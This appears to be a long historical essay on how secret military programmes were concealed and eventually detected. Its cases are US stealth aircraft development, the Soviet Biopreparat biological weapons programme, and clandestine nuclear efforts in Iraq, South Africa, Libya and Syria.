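By the early 1970s Soviet air defences were good enough that an attack by ordinary aircraft would have meant heavy losses. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, trace the F-117 to 1974, when Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official, suggested a combat aircraft that would be much harder to detect. He took the idea to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research. Most of the manufacturers that DARPA approached offered only slight improvements. DARPA had not approached Lockheed, because it did not think of the company as a maker of tactical aircraft, but Lockheed asked to take part without payment. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs.

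The Air Force had little interest in an aircraft that gave up speed and agility to avoid radar. DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, refused to continue without the Air Force's support, since only it could turn a test aircraft into a weapon. The Pentagon's research chief won the service over by promising not to take money from its existing projects, especially the F-16 fighter. Lockheed received the contract for the test aircraft, Have Blue, in 1976. Only about a dozen officials in the Pentagon leadership, DARPA and the Air Force knew of it.

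Have Blue first flew on 1 December 1977. According to Scofield's *1 Dec 1977*, radar engineers rather than aerodynamicists largely determined its shape, and the two aircraft made 88 flights in 18 months. Mechanical problems destroyed both, but the programme still met its test objectives, because it only had to show that an aircraft with a very small radar reflection could be built and flown.

The first successful flights persuaded William Perry, the Pentagon's new research chief, to skip the usual stage of development and prototyping and go straight to an operational aircraft, which he wanted in four years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* reports that the F-117 flew two and a half years after work on it began, and that Lockheed relied on proven components, such as engines from the Navy's F/A-18 fighter and parts of the flight controls from the F-16. This meant Lockheed could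 concentrate its new work on the shape and the coatings.

The first F-117 unit became operational in October 1983, nearly five years after work on the aircraft began and about seven years after the Have Blue contract. Have Blue first flew less than two years after that contract, but the F-117 fleet took more than twelve years to complete. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It’s Been Flying 5 Years*, an Associated Press report from November 1988, put deliveries at 52 of the 59 aircraft ordered.

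Some demonstrators never lead to an operational force, or do so only indirectly. Cheney and Van Atta describe Amber, a classified drone that DARPA began funding in 1984 and that flew in 1986. It worked well, but the Navy, which took over the programme in 1987, had other priorities, and Amber's developer could not survive without orders. The CIA used a few of the drones. About a decade passed before a descendant of Amber, the Predator, entered regular military service. The technical work had taken two years, and most of the delay came from finding a service that wanted the drone.

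### What outsiders saw

Many people saw the U-2 without learning anything about the programme. American airline pilots were the first outsiders to notice it. In the mid-1950s airliners flew at 10,000 to 20,000 feet, and nobody thought a manned aircraft could fly above 60,000. In the early evening, a pilot already in darkness could look up and see a U-2's silver wings still catching the sun. Air Force UFO investigators checked reports of such sightings against the U-2's flight logs, but could not tell the letter writers what they had seen. Pedlow and Welzenbach attribute more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s and most of the 1960s to the U-2 and its successor, OXCART.

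Suppliers could learn more about a secret aircraft from an order than a witness could from a sighting. When Johnson ordered altimeters calibrated to 80,000 feet for the U-2, the manufacturer was surprised, because its instruments went only to 45,000. The CIA briefed a few of the company's officials and invented a cover story about experimental rocket planes. The order had nearly revealed the aircraft's most important secret, its altitude, long before any foreign radar could measure it.

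CIA officials had assured Eisenhower that Soviet radar might not detect the U-2, or would at worst pick up occasional, vague signs of it. They had relied on a study of Soviet radars from the Second World War and on tests with American radars, which were worse than the Soviet ones at finding high-altitude targets. In May 1956 the CIA's own Office of Scientific Intelligence concluded that the Soviets would detect the aircraft but would probably be unable to track it consistently. This warning seems to have had little effect on the people running the project.

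The office was right on both counts. On 20 June radars in Eastern Europe picked up the first operational flight, over Poland and East Germany, but their operators misread its altitude as 42,000 feet. Soviet radar detected the first two flights over the Soviet Union, on 4 and 5 July, and fighters tried but failed to reach them. On 10 July the Soviet government sent a protest giving details of both routes. The note left out the parts over Moscow and Leningrad, where radar had lost the aircraft, and described the single-engined U-2 as a "twin-engine medium bomber". Soviet officials had probably taken it for a version of the Canberra, a bomber the British had used for an earlier overflight.

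The detection lag was 19 months, measured to the first overflight of the Soviet Union. The U-2 stayed secret while Lockheed was building it, but the Soviets detected it almost as soon as the CIA began flying it over their territory. They needed almost four more years to shoot one down there, which gave them a wreck to examine and a pilot to put on trial.

The science behind the F-117 was public from the start. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) recounts how Northrop's engineers read translated Soviet journals in which the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had shown how to calculate how edges scatter radar waves. Northrop's work on applying this theory to aircraft was at first unclassified, and the Air Force shared it with Lockheed. The Soviet military took no interest in using the theory for aircraft. Strict secrecy began only in 1977, so it protected the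 engineering and test results much more than the theory.

In 1980, about four years after the Have Blue contract, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, publicly disclosed that the United States was developing stealth technology. Reporters then spent years guessing about a stealth fighter. By 1986 the model company Testor was selling a plastic kit of the supposed aircraft as the F-19. The National Interest's *The F-19 Fighter Never Was* quotes a newspaper story about the kit from that year, which called earlier reports about the aircraft "sketchy and unconfirmed". Ron Wyden, then a member of the House of Representatives, held one of the kits up at a hearing that July. Mental Floss' *The ’80s Toy That Was Considered a Threat to National Security* quotes his complaint that a model company was selling what he, as a congressman, was "not even allowed to see".

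Wyden's concern about the shape was unfounded. The Aviationist's *F-19 Stealth Fighter* (2024) explains that John Andrews, a designer at Testor, invented the F-19, which looked completely different from the F-117. The shape mattered because it largely determined how the aircraft reflected radar. When the Pentagon acknowledged the fighter in November 1988, the Associated Press called it a "poorly kept secret". That was fair as far as the aircraft's existence went, but the public learned of its existence well before it learned anything reliable about how it worked. None of this shows what Soviet intelligence knew, since a spy with access to the real design would have had no reason to correct the model kit publicly.

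### The B-2 and the cost of secrecy

The B-2 stealth bomber was a much larger programme than the earlier ones and lacked several of the conditions that had helped them. It began in 1979 as a high-altitude aircraft. In 1981 an exercise against simulated Soviet air defences convinced the Air Force that the bomber would also have to fly low, where gusts could make it unstable, and Northrop had to redesign it. The U-2's designers, by contrast, had been free to ignore everything except altitude. Northrop also needed thousands of new workers, each with a security clearance, and had to turn a disused car factory near Los Angeles into a secure plant.

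The Air Force showed the B-2 to the public in November 1988 and first flew it the following July, about ten years after the programme began. It first used the bomber in combat in 1999. After the government cut the planned order from 132 aircraft to 20, the total cost was $44.7 billion, or more than $2 billion per aircraft. Much of that unit cost reflects the cut, since development cost the same however many aircraft the Air Force bought.

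The Pentagon annoyed Congress by keeping the cost secret as well as the technology. Collier reports that only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes. Senator John Glenn warned the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that refusing to release the B-2's cost was eroding support for it. In 1986 Les Aspin and Bill Dickinson, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to ask Weinberger for the basic figures. They accepted that some programmes had to be secret but wanted "the maximum portion of our defense effort" to be in the open. Weinberger released some of the figures.

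Congress's defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 then kept certain features of the B-2 classified but ordered the defence secretary to release other information about it. The same act created the advance-notice rule for special access programmes. Collier presents this as evidence that oversight and secrecy can coexist. It probably is, in the sense that Congress could learn what an aircraft cost without telling Moscow how its shape evaded radar. But the rules came nearly a decade into the B-2's development, too late to influence its main design decisions.

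### The A-12 Avenger II

The next big stealth project was an early test of those rules. In January 1988, about a month after the act became law, the Navy signed a contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12 Avenger II, a stealth attack aircraft for its carriers. (The CIA's OXCART spy plane, also called the A-12, was an unrelated aircraft.) The contract had a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and the first flight was due in June 1990.

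The aircraft became too heavy, and the companies struggled to make its large parts from composite materials. In April 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, reviewed the Pentagon's main aircraft programmes and told Congress that the A-12 was on course. Weeks later the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the first-flight date and exceed the cost ceiling by more than they could absorb. Cheney cancelled the programme on 7 January 1991, three years after the contract, before any aircraft had flown.

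Secrecy made the trouble easier to hide, because special access rules limited how many outside analysts could check the contractors' figures, but it was not the only cause. In late 1990, a Navy inquiry by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach found that cost analysts had warned of a large overrun and that managers had preferred more optimistic estimates. Reports to Congress are of limited use if the people writing them have convinced themselves that the bad news is wrong.

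Secrecy may also have slowed the engineering. The two companies had much less experience of stealth than Lockheed and Northrop, and they later argued in court that the government had withheld essential knowledge gained in earlier programmes. The government replied that trying that claim would expose state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court accepted that the courts could not decide it, and the parties settled the remaining dispute in 2014. Nobody without a clearance can therefore judge how much of the delay came from engineers solving problems that another secret team had already solved.

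### A new fighter, flown in secret

The United States has recently returned to flying secret demonstrators before committing to an aircraft. In September 2020 Will Roper, the Air Force's head of procurement, announced that a full-scale demonstrator for its next fighter had already flown. He did not name the builder or show a picture. The Pentagon had spoken openly since 2015 about a DARPA project to develop such aircraft, so the surprise was how far the work had progressed.

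More details came out in March 2025, when President Trump announced that Boeing would build the fighter, now called the F-47. DARPA said that Boeing and Lockheed Martin had each built a test aircraft, and that these first flew in 2019 and 2022. The public had therefore learned of the first test aircraft within about two years of its first flight, compared with nearly eleven years for Have Blue. The Air Force was still guarding the F-47's shape and released only artists' impressions.

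The step from demonstrator to fighter looks slower for the F-47 than it was for the F-117. In September 2025 General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said that Boeing had begun building the first F-47 and that the goal was to fly it in 2028. That would be nine years after the first demonstrator flew, compared with three and a half years between the first flights of Have Blue and the F-117.

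## The Soviet biological weapons programme, hidden for almost two decades

At the end of 1971 Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme, and in April 1972 they signed a treaty banning such weapons. After that they had to hide the programme's existence, whereas the United States broke no treaty by building stealth aircraft and could reveal them once secrecy had served its purpose. The Soviet Union largely kept its programme hidden until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

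Britain proposed a draft of the Biological Weapons Convention in July 1969, four months before the United States renounced its own biological weapons. The draft would have banned research as well as weapons and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The final treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but permits work on defences such as vaccines. It created no inspectorate like the one that checks nuclear sites.

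### A biochemist looking for money

The Soviet military had worked on germ weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s, some Defence Ministry officials thought this work was pointless for a country with nuclear missiles. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, credits the programme's revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist who wanted to bring genetic engineering to the Soviet Union. Ovchinnikov realised that the leadership would pay for the new biology if it promised a weapon. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody on the party's Central Committee would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

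Supporters of the expansion also argued that the Americans were probably doing the same, a belief American agencies had encouraged. Even after November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Washington stopped the messages in mid-1971. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests the deception may have led the Soviets to make more anthrax. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former officials that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be right, since a false report could enlarge one part of a programme the leadership wanted anyway. Over the next twenty years, Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work.

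### Biopreparat

In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for biotechnology and medicines. The Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate funded it, supervised its work and supplied most of its staff, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. A separate decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, and this real civilian expansion gave the secret military one an innocent explanation.

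Smithson estimates that the whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, including roughly 30,000 at Biopreparat, 15,000 in the 15th Directorate and 10,000 in the Agriculture Ministry. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) gives a similar total but divides it differently, with at least 50,000 people in the Biopreparat system and another 15,000 at military sites. FAS's *Biological Weapons* gives only 25,000 to 32,000. Part of the difference must come from what each source counts, because Biopreparat's 52 sites included garages, workshops and cover operations. The sources also disagree about how much of Biopreparat's work was civilian. FAS describes a staff split about evenly between weapons and medical work, but Davis estimates that civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site.

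Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, which Davis considers modest beside nuclear weapons research. Its pace is harder to measure, because the Soviet Union already had germ weapons in 1971 and the new goal was to improve them by genetic engineering. The council that supervised the science did not approve a plan for this until 1975. Scientists who left the programme later described many laboratory successes. Yet Leitenberg reports that in 1990, more than 18 years after the decision, the stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains.

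The poor state of Soviet biology explains some of the delay. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, had allied himself with Stalin's secret police and suppressed his opponents, which set the field back by decades.

### How 65,000 people kept the secret

Biopreparat's buildings looked ordinary, whereas the Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge were visibly unusual even to people who had no idea what they were for. Laboratories and fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow, are standard equipment for making vaccines, medicines, beer and dairy products. Many Biopreparat plants did make veterinary and pharmaceutical goods, some of them for export. Smithson notes that at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, one of the largest weapons plants, the bunkers were identifiable from above but the other buildings gave no outward sign of what they contained. At least seven or eight plants existed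 mainly to start mass production within a year of an order, so they would not do their most incriminating work until that order came.

New recruits knew little more about the programme's purpose than a satellite analyst would. Most accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, though they noticed odd rules against talking to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. Staff promoted to a second level of secrecy learned that the work had a military use, but their superiors called it a defence against American germ weapons. Only staff at the third level learned that it was offensive. The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave lectures on the supposed American programme. Some scientists found the lectures crude, but they could not check the claims and had good reason not to ask. The KGB watched the staff constantly, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad.

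Even people near the top of the Soviet armed forces may not have known about the programme. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners about strategy and compiled the results in two volumes. Zilinskas points out that neither volume contains the words "biology" or "biological".

Western governments also made the programme easier to hide. After 1969 they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and moved or retired people with the technical knowledge to recognise a germ weapons programme. Davis calls the attitude behind this "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. British and American officials assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would have no use for biological ones.

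### Clues that settled nothing

The analysts who remained had evidence about Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, the programme's main open-air test site. German intelligence files from the Second World War identified the island as a germ weapons test site, and aerial photographs taken in 1957 showed a guarded military installation there. In 1965 American analysts still declined to classify it as a germ weapons site because the test grids looked too small and did not resemble the proving grounds they knew, and the island had no sophisticated airstrip. They expected a rival's facility to look like an American one, the same kind of error Groves had made about Soviet factories.

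In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, which was possible because anthrax occurs in livestock, but this explanation fitted the evidence badly. By March 1980, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims. The symptoms did not match anthrax caught by eating meat or through a cut. Several of the first to die were reservists who had been inside a military compound in the city, and workers bulldozed or paved over large parts of it after the outbreak.

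When the United States publicly challenged the Soviet account in 1982, Moscow repeated it. American officials were right that the anthrax came from the compound but probably wrong about how it escaped. A 1986 Defense Intelligence Agency booklet blamed an explosion that it said released 10 kilograms of spores. Smithson, relying partly on a later defector, attributes the leak to a missing ventilation filter and puts it at about 100 grams. Fieldwork by the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues, published in 1994, supported an airborne release by showing that the victims had been downwind.

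Even for people who rejected the meat story, the Sverdlovsk accident did not by itself prove that the military laboratory was making weapons, because a country may lawfully keep anthrax to develop vaccines. The secrecy and the apparent scale of the leak made an innocent explanation unlikely, but the United States had no right to inspect the compound and could only keep asking questions. The accident also revealed nothing about the civilian organisation, which had become a larger part of the programme than the military site.

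American analysts made bolder estimates in the 1980s. They listed at least seven military facilities, identified the council that supervised the work and concluded from Soviet scientific publications that the country was trying to engineer new agents. They were broadly correct, but few people believed them. Doug MacEachin, who headed arms control work at the CIA, said that the estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". Koblentz (2009) argues that Western intelligence on the Soviet programme was better than people commonly think. That seems fair, because the analysts' suspicions were right years before a witness came forward.

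### Two defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, in October by most accounts but in March according to Zilinskas. He described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. The detection lag for Biopreparat was almost 18 years, measured from the decision of late 1971 to October 1989. For the military side it was arguably about eight years, if the March 1980 evidence on Sverdlovsk counts as good.

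Britain and the United States confronted Moscow about the programme in March 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, but Politburo papers that reached researchers years later show that he knew about it.

The second important defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat. He reached the United States in 1992 and was one of the few people who could describe the whole organisation. His first debriefers were more interested in counting weapons than in the new research, and one army scientist dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy". They took the research seriously only after a veteran of the old American programme joined the sessions.

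Some doubt about Alibek's claims was justified. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he had exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce, though Stepnogorsk's capacity later astonished Western visitors. Smithson repeats Alibek's account of intercontinental missiles armed with germ warheads, and Davis also believes they existed, but Leitenberg found no evidence for them. An insider can establish what a programme is for but still make false or uncheckable claims about what it achieved.

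### What visitors could establish

A British and American team made the first visit to Biopreparat sites, in secret, in January 1991. The Soviet leadership had agreed to visits only at sites it had cleaned beforehand, and staff had memorised cover stories. The visitors still saw features that did not fit the cover story: chambers for testing aerosols and explosives, buildings hardened against attack, and far stricter biological containment than the stated work required. They knew where to go and what to look for only because Pasechnik had told their governments, and even then they had to infer the sites' purpose from the equipment.

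Analysts had no such guide to Iraq's much smaller germ programme, which had about 500 staff. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they searched for biological weapons sites by looking for features like multiple fences, guard towers and heavy air-handling equipment. They correctly identified two sites but missed Al Hakam, the main production plant, which stood in the desert under heavy guard. They also did not suspect a vaccine factory that had no unusual security. Coalition aircraft destroyed an infant milk plant unconnected to the programme. United Nations inspectors spent four years in Iraq before the government admitted, in 1995, that it had made biological agents.

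In both countries, outsiders could see activity, often in some detail, long before they could show its purpose. Better photographs would have helped only a little, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, much as the same data centre can run civilian or military AI. The most useful evidence was whatever the civilian explanation could not account for, such as deaths among soldiers or an insider's testimony.

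### Admission, reversal and continuing doubt

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in January 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, and promised to end the programme. That September a Russian deputy foreign minister said that it had run from 1946 until March 1992. Russia also promised Britain and the United States access to the military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled, and the talks collapsed in 1996. Western aid programmes did open the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, and Leitenberg considers their later civilian work genuine. No outsider has inspected the three main military laboratories.

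Russia later backed away from the admission. Its diplomats went back to blaming contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and under Vladimir Putin the government has maintained that all the Soviet work was defensive. In 2012 Putin included "genetic" weapons in a list of future arms, and the defence minister promised to carry out the plan. Zilinskas finds it hard to imagine a genetic weapon that would not violate the treaty.

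The biological section of the State Department's annual compliance report (2025) has separate entries for Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The Washington Times (2025) summarised the finding on Russia as a concern that its research may not comply with the treaty. According to Smithson, the United States assessed that Russia was "extensively modernizing" facilities inherited from the Soviet programme, including the military institute at Sergiev Posad. New construction there is visible from above, but improving a defensive laboratory would also require new buildings.

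An employee of a plague research institute in Siberia died in October 2026, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, as the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes. The United States warned Moscow that withholding details was contrary to its international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The complaint was about disease reporting, not weapons production. Plague occurs naturally in parts of Siberia, so the institute has an ordinary reason to study it, although the Soviet programme also used anti-plague institutes to look for possible weapons.

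## Nuclear programmes hidden from inspectors: Iraq, South Africa, Libya, Syria and Iran

Unlike the treaty on biological weapons, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provided for inspections, carried out by the IAEA. Even so, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all ran secret nuclear programmes while belonging to it. South Africa built its bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991, so it had no duty to declare them at the time.

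| Programme | Start | Route to bomb material | Furthest stage while secret | First good outside evidence | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1982 | Uranium, mainly by magnetic separation | 8 of 70 main machines running | June 1991: defector, satellite images, inspectors | 9 years |
| South Africa | 1974 | Uranium, by its own gas process | Six bombs | 1977: Soviet satellite | 3 years |
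| Libya | 1995 | Uranium, by purchased centrifuges | A few test machines | October 2003: seized cargo | 8 years |
| Syria | About 2001 | Plutonium, from a reactor | Reactor nearly complete | Spring 2007: photographs from inside | 6 years |
| Iran: centrifuges, including Natanz | 1985 | Uranium, by centrifuges | Plant under construction | August 2002: opposition group | 17 years |
| Iran: Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | Uranium, by centrifuges | Plant under construction | By September 2009: Western intelligence | At most 3 years |
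| Iran: weapons design | Late 1990s | None of its own | Studies and experiments | 2004: leaked documents | About 5 years |

Several start dates are approximate. The table uses the date work began for Iraq, Syria and Fordow, because the approval dates are not public.

### What inspectors could see before 1991

Under the standard safeguards agreement, a government lists the places where it keeps nuclear material and reports how much each one holds. Inspectors measure the material, seal it and install cameras to check that none goes missing. These checks gave them almost no way to find a plant that the government had left off the list.

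Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year. The areas they visited made up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The agency could have asked for a special inspection of the rest. Davis and Kay (1992), who both inspected Iraq after the Gulf War, point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the agency had never done so in any country, and that no member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had given it a reason to start with Iraq.

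Mauricio Baker reviews the usual explanations for this gap in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The negotiators supposedly expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, doubted that many countries could make bomb material on their own, and thought governments would refuse to let inspectors move freely. Baker warns that experts usually offer these explanations with little evidence.

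### Iraq's magnets

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the raid had prompted their secret uranium enrichment programme. Nobody outside Iraq has established what it intended to do with the reactor. From 1982 Iraqi scientists worked on several enrichment methods, mainly magnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge. By 1991 the programme had cost perhaps $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

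Iraq's choice of enrichment method helped to hide its programme. It rejected gas diffusion partly because it thought the purchases would attract attention. Magnetic separation needed vacuum parts, electronics and machine tools that any research laboratory could buy without a licence. The enormous iron cores for the magnets were harder to explain, so the state electricity company ordered them in rough form from European foundries, and Iraqi plants machined them to shape. Iraqi engineers started from Manhattan Project data that the United States had published long before.

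The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts had dismissed magnetic separation because it had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s, and that they expected Iraq to use centrifuges. The Iraqis had improved the old machines with microprocessors and computer-aided manufacturing, and they cared less about cost than a commercial company would. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider magnetic separation a major intelligence error, which the IAEA and independent experts also made.

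Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build the production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, then used the plans to build a copy at Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya had no air defences or rows of fences because the surrounding district was a military exclusion zone. During the Gulf War, American planners thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They learned of its importance by accident, after a pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people rushing to remove equipment. Heavy bombers then destroyed the site.

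Even then nobody knew what the plant did. Inspectors who visited it in May 1991 ruled out centrifuges and missiles. They noted 132 large transformers feeding a single building, which did not fit Iraq's explanation that the plant manufactured transformers. While they were in the country, an Iraqi engineer defected and described a huge magnetic separation project. As soon as the team left, satellite images showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The building's purpose became much clearer when Manhattan Project veterans studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

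The next team went looking for the discs. Iraqi guards kept it out of one military camp for three days, and the camp was empty when the inspectors got in. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another camp near Fallujah. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by a back gate. Two inspectors drove around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnets while Iraqi security men fired at them. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work and almost 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

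How close Iraq had come to a bomb is less certain. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. FAS says that in January 1991 the magnetic plant was years from completion and Iraq was still testing single centrifuges. The slower estimate looks more accurate, because Iraq had been installing about one magnetic separator a month, and at that rate the remaining 62 would have taken five more years. Tarmiya had produced only about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent, far below bomb grade.

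After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to turn the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel into a weapon, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The IAEA was already safeguarding that fuel, so a regular inspection might have exposed the diversion, but possibly too late to stop it.

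### The weapons Iraq no longer had

Twelve years later the United States and Britain made the opposite mistake. IAEA inspectors had spent most of the 1990s dismantling the Iraqi programme. By the time they left in 1998, they had destroyed, removed or disabled all of Iraq's means of making significant amounts of bomb material and taken the existing material out of the country, according to a summary of the agency's findings published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and in January 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence of continuing nuclear work.

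The American and British governments still said Iraq had illegal weapons, and invaded in March. American officials had said that imported aluminium tubes were parts for centrifuges, but the IAEA found that they fitted an Iraqi rocket project. David Kay, who had led the team that chased the trucks in 1991, ran the search for weapons after the invasion. His group found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

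The embarrassment of 1991 made this error more likely. Officials had learned that Iraq could pass inspections for years while running a secret programme, that it might use a method nobody expected, and that it bulldozed buildings to hide evidence. When inspectors found nothing in 2003, many therefore took it as a sign of good concealment. Iraq's 12,000-page declaration of December 2002 reinforced this view, because it contained almost no new evidence and left old questions about its chemical and biological weapons unanswered.

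Finding nothing is strong evidence that no programme exists only if the searchers would probably have found one. Suppose an official initially thinks a secret programme is as likely as not. If inspectors would catch only 30 per cent of such programmes, finding nothing lowers the probability to 41 per cent. If they would catch 90 per cent, it falls to 9 per cent. The inspections of the 1980s were close to the 30 per cent case, since inspectors saw only what Iraq chose to declare. In 2003 they could visit any building without notice and test it for traces of uranium, so finding nothing was much stronger evidence than officials acknowledged.

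### Stronger inspections, for states that accept them

After 1991 the IAEA began using powers it had neglected. It demanded the designs of new plants earlier and took environmental samples, which means wiping surfaces and analysing the dust. Enrichment releases tiny particles of uranium, and a laboratory can tell from a few of them how highly the uranium was enriched.

Inspectors needed new agreements to gain other powers, so from the late 1990s the agency offered governments an Additional Protocol, which requires them to report uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location with 24 hours' notice, though a government may offer a nearby place if it cannot grant access. Each country has to accept the protocol separately, and Syria never brought one into force.

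### The Syrian reactor

Syria built its reactor in the eastern desert near the Euphrates. American intelligence officials later told Congress that construction had begun in about 2001, with North Korean help, and that the design closely followed that of the Yongbyon reactor, where North Korea makes plutonium.

The Syrian reactor never ran, so it gave off no heat for satellites to detect. A running reactor that can make ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect, according to *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 study by the National Academies, a body that advises the US government. The study concluded that hiding plutonium production was practically impossible.

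Until then the only visible trace was a building, which Syria had disguised. Workers added thin outer walls and a light roof so that it no longer looked like the reactor at Yongbyon from above. They ran the cooling pipes underground, and the site had none of the obvious fences and air defences that analysts associate with important secret sites.

American intelligence had suspected nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea since the late 1990s. By 2006 analysts had found the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was for. The barite orders described earlier were consistent with a reactor, but also with the hospital radiation rooms that Syria mentioned. In the spring of 2007 Israel and the United States obtained photographs taken inside the building during construction. These showed the steel lining of a reactor vessel and the openings for fuel and control rods, arranged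 as at Yongbyon. Another picture showed a senior North Korean nuclear official standing beside the head of Syria's atomic energy agency.

Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. Neither Israel nor the United States told the IAEA what the building had been, and the United States did not publish its evidence until April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these had come from the Israeli bombs, which the IAEA thought unlikely. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. This was a decade after construction began and about four years after Israel and the United States had reached the same view.

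The photographs showed that the building was a reactor, but did not fully establish the project's purpose. To make a bomb, Syria would also have needed a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and nobody has publicly identified one. American officials told Congress that they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence, on the direct evidence, that Syria had a weapons programme. They still suspected one because the reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research.

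### South Africa's bombs and Libya's purchases

South Africa authorised work on a nuclear explosive in 1974 and had its first device by 1979. According to the National Academies, about 1,000 people in total worked on the secret weapons programme, with no more than 300 at any one time. Thousands more worked in uranium mining and enrichment, which were not secret. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that a Soviet satellite had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa abandoned the site and went on to build six bombs without a full test.

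Foreign governments therefore knew after three years that South Africa was working on a bomb. The public had no confirmation until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them. South Africa gave the IAEA its production records, a list of the people involved and permission to go anywhere. The agency recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day. Even with this help, it could account for the uranium only to within 25 kilograms, which is about 5 per cent of the stock and the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

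Libya tried to buy nuclear weapons technology, whereas South Africa had developed its own. Libya's supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s and used them for Pakistan's bomb. His network of middlemen and workshops later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya decided in 1995 to restart its nuclear work, received its first centrifuges in 1997 and then ordered parts for about 10,000 more. Khan's network also sold Libya drawings of a warhead.

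Because Libya relied on one supplier, A. Q. Khan's network, its programme was exposed once outsiders began watching that network. By 2000 British intelligence believed that Khan had a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities stopped the ship *BBC China* on its way to Libya and seized crates of centrifuge parts. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and in December it announced that it would give up the programme, which had not produced any bomb material.

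### Natanz, Fordow and Iran's weapons work

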